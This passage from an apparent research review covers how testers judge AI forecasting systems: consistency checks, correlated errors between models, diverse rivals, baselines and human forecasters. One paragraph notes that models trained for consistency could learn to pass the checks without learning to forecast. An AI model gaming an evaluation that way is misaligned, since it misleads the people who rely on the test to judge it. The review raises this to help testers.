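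The results also depend on how the tester asks the questions. Andrews and Sarkar put each question in a separate session and found that irrelevant details in the prompt could make a model's forecasts ten times more inconsistent. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on two measures of how consistent their forecasts were across the possible outcomes of one event. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) asks related questions both in separate sessions and within one chat, and treats consistency within a chat as the weaker requirement.

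Another check is whether a forecaster's revisions are predictable. They should not be, because a forecaster who expects to become more confident should already be more confident. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies this idea to models as they reason about Metaculus and Polymarket questions.

### Why consistency is not knowledge

A forecaster can pass all of these checks without knowing anything about the world. Andrews and Sarkar describe one who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent, which is absurd but perfectly consistent. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50 percent to everything passes three of their ten checks. An ignorant forecaster can pass all ten by treating each basic event as a fair coin toss and calculating the other probabilities from that. He would give A and B 50 percent each, and both together 25 percent.

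Making a system more consistent doesn't reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues corrected a model's forecasts to make them more consistent with one another, and saw no reliable gain in accuracy. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues corrected GPT-5.1's forecasts on ForecastBench questions in several ways.

| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Violations of the rules |
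|---|---|---|
| Adjust the numbers until they obey the rules | −2.8% | None left |
| Ask a language model to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | None left |
| Train a model to reconcile them, using the reasoning behind each forecast | −9.3% | Down by 82 to 90% |

The trained model improved the Brier score by only 2.7 percent when Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning. Most of its gain therefore came from evidence in the reasoning rather than from consistency itself.

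*Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that developers can also train models to be consistent. Such training may weaken the link between consistency and accuracy, because a system could learn to pass the checks without learning to forecast.

Consistency checks are little help against shared errors. Two systems that both give an event an 80 percent chance of happening and a 20 percent chance of not happening are consistent, even if the true probability is 50 percent. A tester can use the checks to reject a system whose forecasts contradict each other, but not to decide between two systems that both pass.

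In AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. The judge doesn't need to know the outcome, so debate can cover questions that never resolve, but a judge who falls for a bad argument may pick the wrong system.

### Finding rivals that make different mistakes

Choosing systems from different developers reduces shared errors less than one might expect. On the leaderboard where models shared 60 percent of their wrong answers, Kim and colleagues found that having the same developer accounted for only about 2 points. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge which of two answers is better. Leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a model with openly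 available weights was only 0.07. The tester should therefore measure how much candidates' errors overlap instead of relying on company names.

A rival whose errors differ still needs some forecasting skill. *TimeSeek* (2026) compared models' errors with those of prediction markets. Intellect-3's errors overlapped least with the market's, but it did poorly on the questions where the market was most uncertain. Weaker systems can still be worth including. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combined pairs of weaker models on ForecastBench questions. In 11 of 16 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the group's strongest model. Each group had about 70 such pairs, so luck may have helped the best pair.

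*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) finds that, past a certain point, adding more models cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from difficulties they all share.

The tester can also give each system different information. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), reports that systems with separate evidence are less likely to herd than systems that all read the same material. It also reports that discussion improved forecasts in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same model. In a contest, however, a system may win only because it received better articles. The tester can reduce this problem by assigning the evidence at random for each question. She can't give the systems separate training, so they may still misread different articles in the same way.

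Begin and colleagues assigned roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, to copies of one model. This lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. Using different models lowered the correlation to 0.40.

The easiest safeguard is to include a simple baseline in every contest. When both systems forecast 80 percent and the true probability is 50 percent, a baseline that always forecasts 50 percent gains an average of 0.223 in log score per question against each of them. After about 13 questions, that average lead amounts to 20-to-1 evidence in its favor. For most real questions, a better baseline is how often similar events have happened in the past. But a baseline exposes only errors that it doesn't share. If the true probability is 95 percent on half of the questions and 65 percent on the other half, the past frequency is 80 percent, so a baseline that uses it matches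 the systems' forecasts and can't expose their errors.

Human forecasters who can tell some of these questions apart can help with such errors, even if they are less accurate overall. Their errors seem to differ from those of AI systems. *TimeSeek* found that the correlation between the size of a model's error and the size of the market's was only 0.19 to 0.41, depending on the model. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the plain average of several models' forecasts had about twice the Brier score of a human prediction market, though a market is a harder standard than a panel of people who each answer once.

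People may still share some of the models' errors. Spiro compared how far human forecasters and the three models were off in different subject areas. On questions that resolved before the release of ChatGPT, the two patterns were already similar (a correlation of 0.87), which suggests that the models picked up these errors from human writing. The evidence is weak, because the comparison covers only five subject areas and the correlation for later questions was −0.28. If the models did learn these errors from people, adding people to the contest will not expose them.
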